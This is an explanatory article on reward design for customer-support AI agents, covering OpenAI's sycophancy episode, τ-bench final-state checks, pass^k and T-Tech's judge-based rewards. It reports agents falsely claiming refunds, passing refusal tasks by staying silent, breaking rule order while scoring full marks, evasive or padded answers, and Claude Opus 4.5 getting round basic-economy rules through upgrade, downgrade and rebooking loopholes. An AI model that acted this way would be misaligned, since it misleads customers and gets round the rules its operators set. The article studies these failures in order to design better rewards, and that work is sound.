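According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no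 experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the thumbs signal probably contributed but has not been shown to be the only cause.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so some of the evidence for launching was the same kind of feedback that the model had trained on. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It later said that launching was the wrong decision.

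OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It kept using user feedback. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### What satisfaction adds to the records

There is a good case for keeping satisfaction in some form. The order data may show the same EUR 60 refund for two customers, even though one of them had to send her photo three times and didn't understand when the money would arrive. Customers also notice a rude tone or an unreasonable rule, which the order data doesn't record. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

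The best evidence for this comes from a content recommendation system. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, compared survey answers with behaviour in more than two million interactions. Satisfied users tended to finish more of an item, but users who finished the same share gave widely different ratings.

*Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists three well-known weaknesses of survey data: few customers respond, a rating captures a single moment, and the company can't trace it to a particular interaction. On Christakopoulou's platform, only about 2% of users answered, and most gave high ratings. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 tickets a month would get about 20 answers.

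To deal with the missing answers, the platform trained a model to predict whether a user would have been satisfied with each item. Because unhappy answers were rare, its developers gave them three to five times the weight in training, then corrected the predictions for the extra weight. They multiplied the existing reward, which was based on behaviour such as time spent, by the predicted probability of satisfaction, and set the reward to zero if that probability was 0.75 or lower. An item with a behaviour reward of 10 would get a final reward of 8 at a probability of 0.8, but zero at 0.7. Multiplying without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying use but did not significantly increase satisfying use.

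In a live test lasting more than a month, the version with the cut-off increased satisfying use by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying use by 0.93%. These measures relied on a separate satisfaction model, which makes them more credible than the training reward would be. Likes also rose by 0.53% and dislikes fell by 1.11%, neither of which was used to train the satisfaction model. The gains are small, and the general problem remains open. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) still describes aligning sparse survey answers with much more plentiful behavioural data as difficult.

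A support agent has more opportunity than a recommender to distort its ratings, because it writes the messages that shape the customer's opinion, often before the customer can know whether those messages are true. A recommender picks from existing items, which users rate after watching or reading them.

### Satisfaction as a minor term or as a monitor

Including satisfaction in the reward can be unsafe even at a small weight. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct outcome plus 0.1 times a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. When some rollouts succeed and others fail, the correct outcome dominates, as it should. But if the refund tool returns an error, the agent should tell the customer and hand over the ticket. If all four rollouts fail to do this, their rewards can differ only through the satisfaction score.

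| What the agent does | Satisfaction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the refund has gone through | 0.9 | 0.09 | +1.67 |
| Tells the customer to try again later (two rollouts) | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.33 |
| Admits the error but does not hand over | 0.1 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The mean reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in satisfaction into large advantages, so the update strongly reinforces the lie. Halving the weight on satisfaction would also halve the standard deviation, so the advantages would not change. Without the division, as in T-Tech's version of GRPO, the lie's advantage would be only +0.05, but still positive.

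The shop can avoid this by multiplying the two parts, so that the reward is the outcome times (1 + 0.1 × satisfaction). All four rollouts above would then earn zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the case. When several rollouts are correct, satisfaction favours the clearer or kinder one. A polite, correct refusal is compared only with other answers to the same customer. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for their chatbot, pursuing hearts only when helpfulness is high, but they did not test it.

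This design is reasonably safe if the outcome check also covers what the agent told the customer, and if the satisfaction score reflects what happened. Otherwise, a customer who believes a false statement can raise the reward. A company that can't check its agent's statements, or that collects ratings before customers know the outcome, should use satisfaction only as a monitor. Some developers already measure it separately. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a support agent whose reward includes dialogue quality, compliance with the rules and tool use. Its developers evaluate user experience in blind comparisons.

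Satisfaction can work well as a monitor. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained on heart reactions, the predicted and actual rates of those reactions correlated at 0.95. Han and colleagues recommend using the prediction to help decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A support team should report satisfaction separately for correct refusals, since an agent that refuses more invalid claims may lower the average. If satisfaction rises but the share of correctly resolved tickets does not, the team should read a sample of the highest-rated conversations before releasing the agent.

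## Checking the account records after the conversation

An agent can please a customer by saying that a refund has gone through, even if the shop's records contain no refund. When an agent's job is to change those records, developers can therefore base its reward on what the records contain after the conversation. They let the agent work on a copy of the shop's systems, then compare the copy with what it should contain.

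### From sandbox to score

Developers call this copy a sandbox. Each rollout starts with its own sandbox containing the same customers and orders, and the agent's tools read and change only that data. AWS recommends deleting the sandbox when the rollout ends, even after a crash, so that a refund from one rollout can't appear in another. The tools must also return the same result whenever the agent makes the same call, or two identical rollouts could earn different rewards.

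τ-bench scores its retail and airline tasks in this way. Each task has an answer key that lists the correct changes. When the conversation ends, a program makes those changes to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a total price. The reward is

R = D × I

D is 1 if the two databases match and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if all the required text appears and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies them, so the reward is 0 if a courteous conversation leaves the wrong refund on file, or if the refund is correct but the required information is missing.

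The simulated customer follows instructions, hidden from the agent, that say who the customer is and what they want. *MUA-RL* (2025), which describes training agents in conversation with simulated users, reports that the task writers wrote each instruction so that the rules allow only one correct outcome. Otherwise, a customer who would accept either a refund or a replacement could lead a good agent to leave the database in a state that doesn't match the answer key. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, which *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports in 40% of conversations in the retail tasks.

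### Succeeding eight times out of eight

A shop receives the same kind of request many times and needs the right result each time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

To estimate pass^k, developers run each task n times, count the successes c, and average this quantity over all tasks:

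C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. If n and k are both 8, a task counts only when the agent succeeds in all 8 attempts.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. Suppose a second agent always solves 90 of 100 tasks and never solves the other ten. It also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%. The shop would probably prefer this agent, because those ten kinds of request could go to human operators. When τ-bench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks.

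AWS's training service reports a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the 90% agent scores almost 100%. This helps show whether a model can do a task at all, but a customer who received the wrong refund is not helped by the seven rollouts that went well. Both measures belong in the evaluation, since the reward still scores one rollout at a time.

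### The check for the EUR 60 refund

In the refund case, the answer key contains the starting records plus one photo and one EUR 60 refund, both on the damaged order. The table shows which mistakes a comparison of the final records with the key would catch.

| What the agent does wrong | Does the comparison catch it? | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds EUR 600 | Yes | – |
| Refunds a different order | Yes | – |
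| Also changes the delivery address | Yes, if it covers all the records | – |
| Records the refund, then asks for the photo and saves it | No | The order of the two calls in the log |
| Accepts a photo of an undamaged item | Only if the key for that case says "no refund" | – |
| Never mentions the refund to the customer | No | A search for the amount in the messages |
| Promises the money tomorrow when it takes five days | No | A check of the statement against the rules |

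The comparison has to ignore details that can legitimately vary, such as the exact time the agent recorded the refund, but it should cover records unrelated to the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its checklist for tests of agents. AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps by writing programs, also checks for unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

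The photo is an example of how developers can test an agent's judgment by comparing records. They choose the picture that the simulated customer sends, so they know whether it shows damage. If half the cases pair a picture of an intact item with an answer key that has no refund, an agent that never examines the photo will fail those cases.

A search for "60" in the agent's messages is weaker, because "we cannot refund the EUR 60" also contains it. Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers negation for this reason, along with agents that list every possible answer. With both additions, the reward for the refund becomes

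R = D × P × T

D is 1 if the final records match the key, P is 1 if the agent saved the photo before it recorded the refund, and T is 1 if it told the customer about the refund and said nothing false. A program can compute D and P exactly, but computing T requires something that can judge whether a statement is true.

### Broken rules behind a matching database

On τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, agents have earned the full reward while breaking rules about the order of actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three retail conversations in which the agent changed the items in an order and then the delivery address. The rules lock an order once its items have changed, but the address tool still accepted the update. The final database matched the answer key, and all three conversations earned full reward. The scoring also doesn't cover the rule that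 allows only one tool call at a time, which agents broke in 34.5% of the airline turns that involved tools.

Some of these violations are harmless, such as looking up general product information before the customer has proved her identity, but others could matter a great deal. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke a rule even though the final database was correct.

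It is better to check the order of two actions only when the rules specify it. Comparing the whole sequence of calls with a reference answer would punish harmless differences, such as looking up the customer's order after asking for the photo. τ²-bench can check whether each expected call occurs somewhere in the conversation, but not whether the calls occur in the right order. The ToolSandbox test comes closer by scoring intermediate milestones and forbidden events. The calls that change data deserve most of the attention. *SABER* (2025) found that each additional deviation in such calls cut the odds of success on τ-bench's retail tasks by 87% to 96%. Part of that effect comes from the scoring itself, since a wrong change usually leaves the database in the wrong state.

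A company can also block forbidden changes while the agent is working. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate that compared each proposed change with the airline's rules and the current database. In 100 conversations, the gate let through no change that broke the coded rules and blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the answer keys. Im tested gates that worked from a summary of the evidence and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, these gates rejected valid requests because the summary had left out facts such as the order's status, so a gate apparently needs to read the records themselves.

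Checking the records, despite their gaps, caught violations that a judge model missed. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them, confirming 11 in which the agent had made a change when it should have made none. A judge model that read the transcripts passed ten or all 11, and a stronger one passed six. When given the written rules, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. A simple program also caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent had made one. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the program needs an answer key, which a live service doesn't have. The program also doesn't check whether a change was the right one, so it would pass a refund of EUR 600 even if the amount was wrong. But training cases come with answer keys, so developers can compare the full records against them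 during training.

### An agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench tasks require a refusal, such as when a customer wants to change a ticket that can't be changed under the rules. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, where refusals are rarer, the empty agent passed 6%.

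Stronger models have also scored below this baseline. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 30% on the same 50 airline tasks, in one setting with a general-purpose agent program, and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54%. A real agent can score lower than one that does nothing because some of the changes it attempts are wrong.

Training on such tasks can reinforce silence when the agent should refuse a request. It wouldn't necessarily make the agent silent in other conversations, because silence still earns 0 whenever the customer is entitled to a change. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after delivery. One rollout explains the 30-day limit, another ends the conversation without replying, and two wrongly grant the refund. The first two both earn 1 and have the same advantage, so training reinforces the silence as much as the explanation.

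Developers can fix this by rewarding a refusal only when there is evidence that the agent did the work. The reward for the 40-day case could require that the agent looked up the delivery date and told the customer about the limit. Developers can also pair each refusal with a near-identical case that calls for a refund, such as the same order 12 days after delivery, so that an agent can't pass both by always giving the same response. Running an agent that does nothing through the whole set takes very little effort, and its score shows how many cases can be passed without any work.

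### The ticket that nobody could change

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case in which an agent may have found a good solution and scored zero for it. The airline rules in τ²-bench forbid changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class, and the expected answer was a refusal. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the new model instead found that any customer may change cabin, and that customers in other cabins may change flights. It proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. Anthropic called this "insightful (and legitimate)".

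Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical report published with it, is more critical and describes the upgrade as a loophole that led to an outcome the rules were designed to prevent. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic-economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Anthropic thought sympathy for distressed customers seemed to drive the behaviour. When one simulated customer had to travel after a death in the family, the model's written reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

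There is a good argument that the upgrade was resourceful service. The rules explicitly permit both steps, and the customer pays the difference in fare. Airlines often sell cheap, inflexible tickets so that they can charge more for flexible ones, and this airline might well be glad of the sale. A human clerk who knew about the option and kept quiet would have served the customer badly. In *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the behaviour aligned unless the agent has been told to follow the spirit of the rules.

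The opposing argument is strongest for a variant that the system card also mentions, in which the agent moves the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flights. If the airline refunds the difference, the customer ends up with a basic-economy ticket for a new date, and the restriction has no effect. Cancelling and rebooking can also defeat the restriction. An agent that looks for such workarounds when a customer is upset also treats people unequally, and customers would soon learn which stories persuade it.

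Keeping and paying for the upgrade seems defensible, while reversing it afterwards looks like evasion. The airline should decide what to allow, but its rules didn't settle the question. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the rules said they were meant to prevent modifications by any route, which suggests that the wording was the main problem. The behaviour also lowered the model's score, so it wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense. Training on the answer key behind that score would have taught the model to refuse outright, and perhaps to stop looking for permitted alternatives in other cases too.

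### Writing rules and accepted end states

A rule that forbids one method leaves others open, so it should forbid the outcome instead. The shop's EUR 100 limit has the same weakness as the airline's rule, because an agent could refund a EUR 150 order in two payments of EUR 75. A limit of EUR 100 in total per order would prevent this. If the airline is willing to sell the upgrade, its rules should explicitly allow it and specify whether the customer may downgrade later.

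The answer key must contain every final state the rules accept, as Zhu and colleagues' checklist also requires. For the damaged order, one accepted state has the photo and the EUR 60 refund. Another, accepted if the refund tool returns an error, has no refund but an open case with a human operator. The reward sets D = 1 when the final state matches any state accepted in that situation.

Nobody will think of every final state in advance. Before training, developers can run a strong model several times on each case and collect the final databases that earned 0. If many rollouts end in the same state marked wrong, the owner of the rules should read one of them. The agent may have found a loophole or a legitimate solution, or the answer key may be wrong. The reference solution to at least one τ²-bench airline task now upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights, in the version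 used for *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*.

### Corrections to the benchmark

Wrong answer keys were common in the original airline tasks. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and the leaderboard's cleaned version keeps the other 26. Some of the discarded keys contradicted the rules, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel flights it was forbidden to cancel. If such a key were used as a training reward, the agent would learn to break the rule.

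The required text can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which the customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights cost. The agent correctly told her $708 ($402 plus $306). It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the correct state, but it failed because the answer key required 1628. In training, every correct rollout of this task would receive a reward of 0, and only a rollout that mentioned 1628 could receive more.

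τ²-bench added a telecom version whose design avoids some of these problems. Barres and colleagues generate its tasks by program from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault comes with the calls that create it, the calls that repair it and a condition to test at the end, such as whether the phone has service. The program confirms that the repairs satisfy the conditions and that the task remains unsolved until all of them are in place, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass. Testing conditions also leaves room for different routes to a working phone.

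For the airline tasks, Anthropic wrote its own corrections, which covered the loopholes and various other faults.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good on the original tasks but were ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic had an interest in the result because its own model had partly failed the original test, but it submitted its fixes to the benchmark's developers. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) announced a new version in March that included several changes from Anthropic and many from an audit by Amazon. It also added banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time solved about 25% of these tasks, and about 40% when given exactly the documents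 it needed.

### Results from training

An all-or-nothing reward can be too strict for a weak model to learn from. If a small model solves a banking task in 2% of attempts, there is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that all eight rollouts in a group will fail, so most groups will provide no learning signal.

Training has produced moderate gains on tasks that the untrained model can sometimes solve. For example, it raised the pass rate of Modecrua and colleagues' larger airline agent by 11.5 points. AWS reports that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved its success rate by 13% on an aircraft-inspection task, measured by an exact match with the correct final answer. However, AWS trained that model with partial credit, and the task had no customer. Errors in the tests also make these gains harder to interpret, since Anthropic's corrections moved Opus 4.5's score by 17.7 points without any training.

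Final-state rewards also don't measure how much work the customer does, which matters for agents like the telecom one that relied on the customer to make repairs. The agent earns the same reward for a working phone whether the customer followed two instructions or 20. A company that wants to spare its customers that work has to count their steps separately.

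## Scoring written answers with verified claims and a judge model

A program can confirm that a refund is on file, but it can't check whether the agent explained the refund truthfully. Some support agents, such as T-Tech's referral agent, change no records, so the program has nothing to compare. The referral agent's reward had to be based almost entirely on what it wrote. Stoianov and colleagues used human operators' replies in the same conversations as a guide to what a useful answer should mention.

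### Why a correct operator reply can be a poor target

Suppose the customer with the damaged order writes again a day after the shop recorded her EUR 60 refund to ask when the money will arrive. An operator tells her five things: the refund is on file, it will go back to her card, it takes up to five days, she should write again if it is late, and the courier has accepted blame for the damage. The agent can find the first claim in the order record and the next three in the shop's help documents, but the courier's admission is in a claims system that only operators can open.

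Because of gaps like this one, only 74.8% of T-Tech's 8,680 operator claims were fully supported. The company checked the claims with Walker, a checking agent built on the language model GPT-5.2. Walker splits each reply into single factual claims and questions, then searches for evidence in the agent's documents and the customer data recorded at the time. It labels each claim as supported, partly supported or not found.

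Of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 concerned missing or ambiguous customer data. Another 580 concerned general rules that the documents left out, and 480 concerned procedures, such as whether support can reconsider a decision. T-Tech's editors and developers used lists of these claims to extend the documents and tools. For example, one operator had mentioned how long the system takes to update a customer's status after she meets an offer's conditions. No document gave the period, so an editor added that it is 96 hours.

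In a check of 100 examples, 66% of the gaps Walker reported were real, and it found 90% of the real gaps. If those rates hold for all 8,680 claims, about 18.5% of the claims lacked full support (25.2% × 0.66 / 0.90), rather than the 25.2% that Walker flagged. For a reward, wrongly flagging a claim is safer than missing a gap. A wrongly flagged claim drops out of the list of things worth mentioning, so the agent only loses credit for saying it. When Walker misses a gap, the agent earns credit for repeating something it can't know. At the same rates, only about 2.5% of the claims labelled as supported would be missed gaps.

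The agent that met the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases was trained to imitate replies from which the unsupported claims had been deleted. Stoianov and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten replies were still useful, but they suggest that the deletions sometimes removed the claims that mattered. If the customer above had asked who was to blame for the damage, deleting the courier's admission would leave a reply about payment times. A reward can instead treat the operator's reply as a list of facts worth mentioning and let the agent write its own answer.

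### Precision, coverage and how to combine them

T-Tech's reward starts from two scores. Precision, p, measures how well the evidence the agent had during a rollout supports the factual claims in its answer. Coverage, c, measures how much of the operator's verified content the answer conveys. A judge model, GPT-5.5, reads all the rollouts of a case side by side and gives each one both scores, so the scores are graded judgments, not exact counts. The invented example below uses simple fractions instead.

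The agent writes two replies to the customer waiting for her refund. The cautious reply says that the money will go back to her card and that this will take up to five days. Both claims are supported, so its precision is p = 2/2 = 1, but it conveys only two of the operator's four verified claims, so its coverage is c = 2/4 = 0.5. The full reply conveys all four but adds two unsupported claims, that the courier has accepted blame and that a EUR 10 voucher is on its way. Its coverage is 1, but its precision is 4/6, or 0.67.

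A reward based only on precision would favour the cautious reply, while one based only on coverage would favour the full reply. T-Tech trained a model with each reward and tested the models on the 500 held-out conversations.

| Training reward | Text answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
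| Coverage of verified claims alone | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision and coverage combined (F1) | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

A judge model flagged any answer that contained an unsupported or distorted statement or broke a response rule. T-Tech calls the share of flagged answers the hallucination rate. The precision reward made the agent evasive, because a short reply that left part of the question unanswered could still score well. Because the coverage reward didn't penalize unsupported additions, the agent trained on it made more of them than the untrained model. Rewarding all operator claims, including those Walker couldn't verify, was worse still, with 82.4% of answers flagged.

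Researchers have found the same evasiveness in models that answer general factual questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding precision alone led their model at Meta to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well led to padding. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added a third term, which rewards an answer only if a judge prefers it to one from a reference model.

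T-Tech's coverage score partly blocks this shortcut because it counts only what an operator told this customer. But true, irrelevant facts could still raise precision. If the full reply added six true statements about the shop, 10 of its 12 claims would have support and p would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, even with the voucher still in the reply. The problem may persist even when the reward includes a relevance term. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with Meta's reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. Their run used only about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

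To combine the two scores, T-Tech first used the harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2pc / (p + c)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The cautious reply earns 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, and the full reply earns 0.80. Training with the F1 reward produced an agent that addressed more customers' needs than training with the precision reward did, but more of its answers were flagged.

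### Searching before answering

The models trained with F1 almost stopped opening the company's documents. They could often guess the rule from earlier cases, and nothing in the reward favoured looking it up. Stoianov and colleagues therefore added a retrieval bonus:

r_ret = 0.2pq

Here q is the share of the relevant document sections that the agent opened, or zero if the case needs none. The bonus also depends on p, so the agent can't earn much by opening the right section and then misreporting it. Flagged answers fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but the agent also answered fewer cases in text (down from 81.2% to 70.0%).

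Doubling the bonus to 0.4pq raised the flagged share to 30.7%, likely because T-Tech caps the total reward at 1. Suppose an agent opens every relevant section and writes an answer with p = 0.8 and c = 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.69. With the smaller bonus, the answer earns 0.85, so removing its unsupported claims would still raise the reward. With the doubled bonus, it reaches the cap even though a fifth of its claims are unsupported.

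Better search results would probably not have helped much more. When T-Tech gave the final agent exactly the passages it needed in 207 conversations that depended on the documents, the share of flagged answers fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

### Penalties for broken rules

An answer can be true and still break the company's rules. T-Tech's tools show how much a customer will earn for inviting a friend, but its rules forbid telling the friend. T-Tech therefore added a second score, g, for how well each answer followed the rules, and multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g. An answer that broke the rules badly kept 40% of its reward. The change reduced the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 17.2% and raised the share of cases answered in text to 79.8%.

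T-Tech then replaced F1 with a formula that puts more weight on precision:

p(0.3 + 0.7c)

The reason is that F1 increases only slightly when an answer with low coverage drops its unsupported statements. Suppose an answer conveys only a fifth of the verified claims (c = 0.2). Removing all its unsupported statements raises p from 0.5 to 1, but raises F1 only from 0.29 to 0.33. The score under the new formula doubles, from 0.22 to 0.44. The new formula also gives some credit to a well-supported answer that mentions nothing on the operator's list, where F1 gives zero. The share of flagged answers fell again, to 12.3%.

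The most useful change came from support-quality assessors, who read 674 of the agent's answers and wrote down what was wrong with them. For example, the agent confused the inviter with the friend, left out when a bonus would be paid and ignored a customer's frustration. T-Tech grouped the comments, dropped matters of taste such as greetings, and turned the rest into 14 yes-or-no checks. It kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations and flagged the agent significantly more often than human operators. That comparison is sensible because a check that experienced operators fail just as often may be too strict or may measure something unimportant.

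The ten checks cover rules and privacy, explanations of bonuses, and relevance, including misleading extra detail. Each has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, with the highest weights on mandatory rules and forbidden disclosures. The weights of the failed checks add up to b. A separate score, s, rises from 0 to 1 as the answer misses the customer's need. For an ordinary text answer, the penalty factor is then

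w_rule = 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v), where v = min(1, b + 0.15s)

The score s also limits coverage, to at most 1 − s, so an answer can't earn full coverage by reciting facts beside the point. The result, c_eff, replaces c. If the agent honestly says that it can't answer something its sources don't cover, c_eff is at least 0.5. This makes the final reward

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c_eff) + r_ret) × w_rule × w_traj

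The last factor, w_traj, lowers the reward for malformed output and for rollouts of more than 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It changed each of the three offline measures by at most one point (last two rows of the table).

| Reward | Text answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with retrieval bonus | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| The same, with the rule penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
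| F1 replaced by the new formula | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Rule penalty replaced by the ten weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| The same, with w_traj (final reward) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The step that added the ten checks raised the agent's score for meeting customers' needs by ten points and reduced flagged answers. No earlier step had improved both by much. But this step also introduced the penalty for missing the customer's need, which is close to what the middle column measures, so the checks may account for only part of the improvement. T-Tech didn't test the checks one by one.

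### The two replies under the final reward

The agent that wrote the cautious reply opened one of the two relevant document sections, so q = 0.5, while the agent that wrote the full reply opened both. The shop has a check against promising compensation that isn't on file, with a weight of 0.5. The voucher fails this check, so v = 0.5 and w_rule = 0.7. Both replies answer the question and neither is too long.

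| Reward | Cautious reply | Full reply with two unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Coverage alone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| F1 with retrieval bonus | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) with retrieval bonus | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Final reward, with the check | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The new formula narrows the gap between the replies, but without the check, the reply that invents a voucher would still score higher. A company that adopts this design therefore needs a specific check for each kind of costly false statement, because precision counts an invented voucher and a harmless remark about the courier as one unsupported claim each.

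If a third rollout conveys the four verified claims and nothing else, it scores the full 1.00 and the group's mean rises to 0.77. In T-Tech's version of GRPO, the advantages of the three rollouts are −0.02, −0.21 and +0.23. So training favours cautious answers only until the model starts to produce answers that are both complete and supported.

Under this reward, handing a case to an operator earns nothing unless the customer seems to be asking for one or the case appears to need neither documents nor customer data. Even then, the handoff earns less if another rollout produced a higher-scoring written answer. This may partly explain why the final agent answered 88.9% of test cases in text, although every test conversation had originally gone to a human operator.

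### A reward for sounding like an operator

Before the final reward, T-Tech tried one that rewarded answers for resembling good operator replies. It sorted conversations into 15 kinds and wrote a template for each, with the expected order of points, level of detail and tone. It replaced coverage in the F1 formula with a score weighted 70% on resemblance to the template and 30% on attention to the customer's need.

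In an offline test on a separate set of conversations, a judge model preferred this agent's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The judge matched human opinion reasonably well. On 1,500 pairs of answers, its agreement with the majority of three people was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. T-Tech then tested both agents in its nine-day trial with live customers.

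| System | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer, compared with the old bot | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scripted bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5, not trained by T-Tech | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Trained on operator style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Trained with the final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

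The agent trained with the style reward ranked last among the trained agents on closure. It saved less than half as much operator time as the agent trained with the final reward, which also made fewer critical errors. The judge measured resemblance well enough, but resemblance poorly predicted whether an answer would settle the case. A team that validates its judge only against human ratings would not discover this.

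GPT-5.5 closed slightly more conversations than any trained agent. T-Tech still wanted its own model to control running costs and avoid depending on an outside supplier.

### How the agent did in live service

In the larger eight-day test, the new agent raised closure by 17.5 percentage points, and fewer of its customers came back over every period T-Tech measured. The share who returned was 3.7 points lower after 24 hours, 5.2 after 48 hours and 2.9 after five days. The smaller gap at five days suggests that some customers had only delayed their return. But if most of the additional closures had left customers without help, repeat contact should have risen.

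Experts found at least one error of any severity in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the bot's. Nearly all of the improvement came from one category, actions unrelated to what the customer needed, which fell from 17.1% with the bot to 1.5% with the agent. Advice unrelated to the customer's need rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, and average satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent (4.38 against 4.45), though chance could explain both differences. After launch, reviewers recorded an error of some kind in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations.

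The test compared whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. One tool that the bot lacked can account for at most two points of the 17.5-point gain, because the agent used it in only 2.0% of conversations. The comparison with the imitation-trained agent is better evidence for the reward, because both agents started from the same model.

### Fewer false statements, less attention to the customer's need

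The final agent addressed the customer's need in 71.5% of the offline cases, compared with 89.0% for the untrained model. That is a serious loss, but the untrained model's figure includes many answers that were on topic but wrong. A fairer comparison multiplies the share of cases answered in text by the share of those answers without a flag. By this measure, the untrained model gave an unflagged answer in about 23% of cases, the imitation-trained agent in 52% and the final agent in 81%.

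The final agent gave a clean answer that met the need in at least about 53% of cases (81.3 + 71.5 − 100). This minimum assumes that every answer that missed the need was otherwise clean. It is just above the imitation-trained agent's maximum of 52%, although that agent may also have served some customers well by handing them over.

The judge flagged 6.0% of the imitation-trained agent's answers for bringing in outside knowledge, but only 0.8% of the final agent's. The share of answers that distorted evidence the agent had been given fell much less, from 10.2% to 8.0%. Stoianov and colleagues give a constructed example of such a distortion, in which the agent reads that the system updates a customer's status within 96 hours and tells her that her bonus will arrive within 96 hours. A reward for precision apparently teaches an agent to stay close to its sources sooner than it teaches the agent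 to read them correctly. It also doesn't protect customers if the source is wrong.

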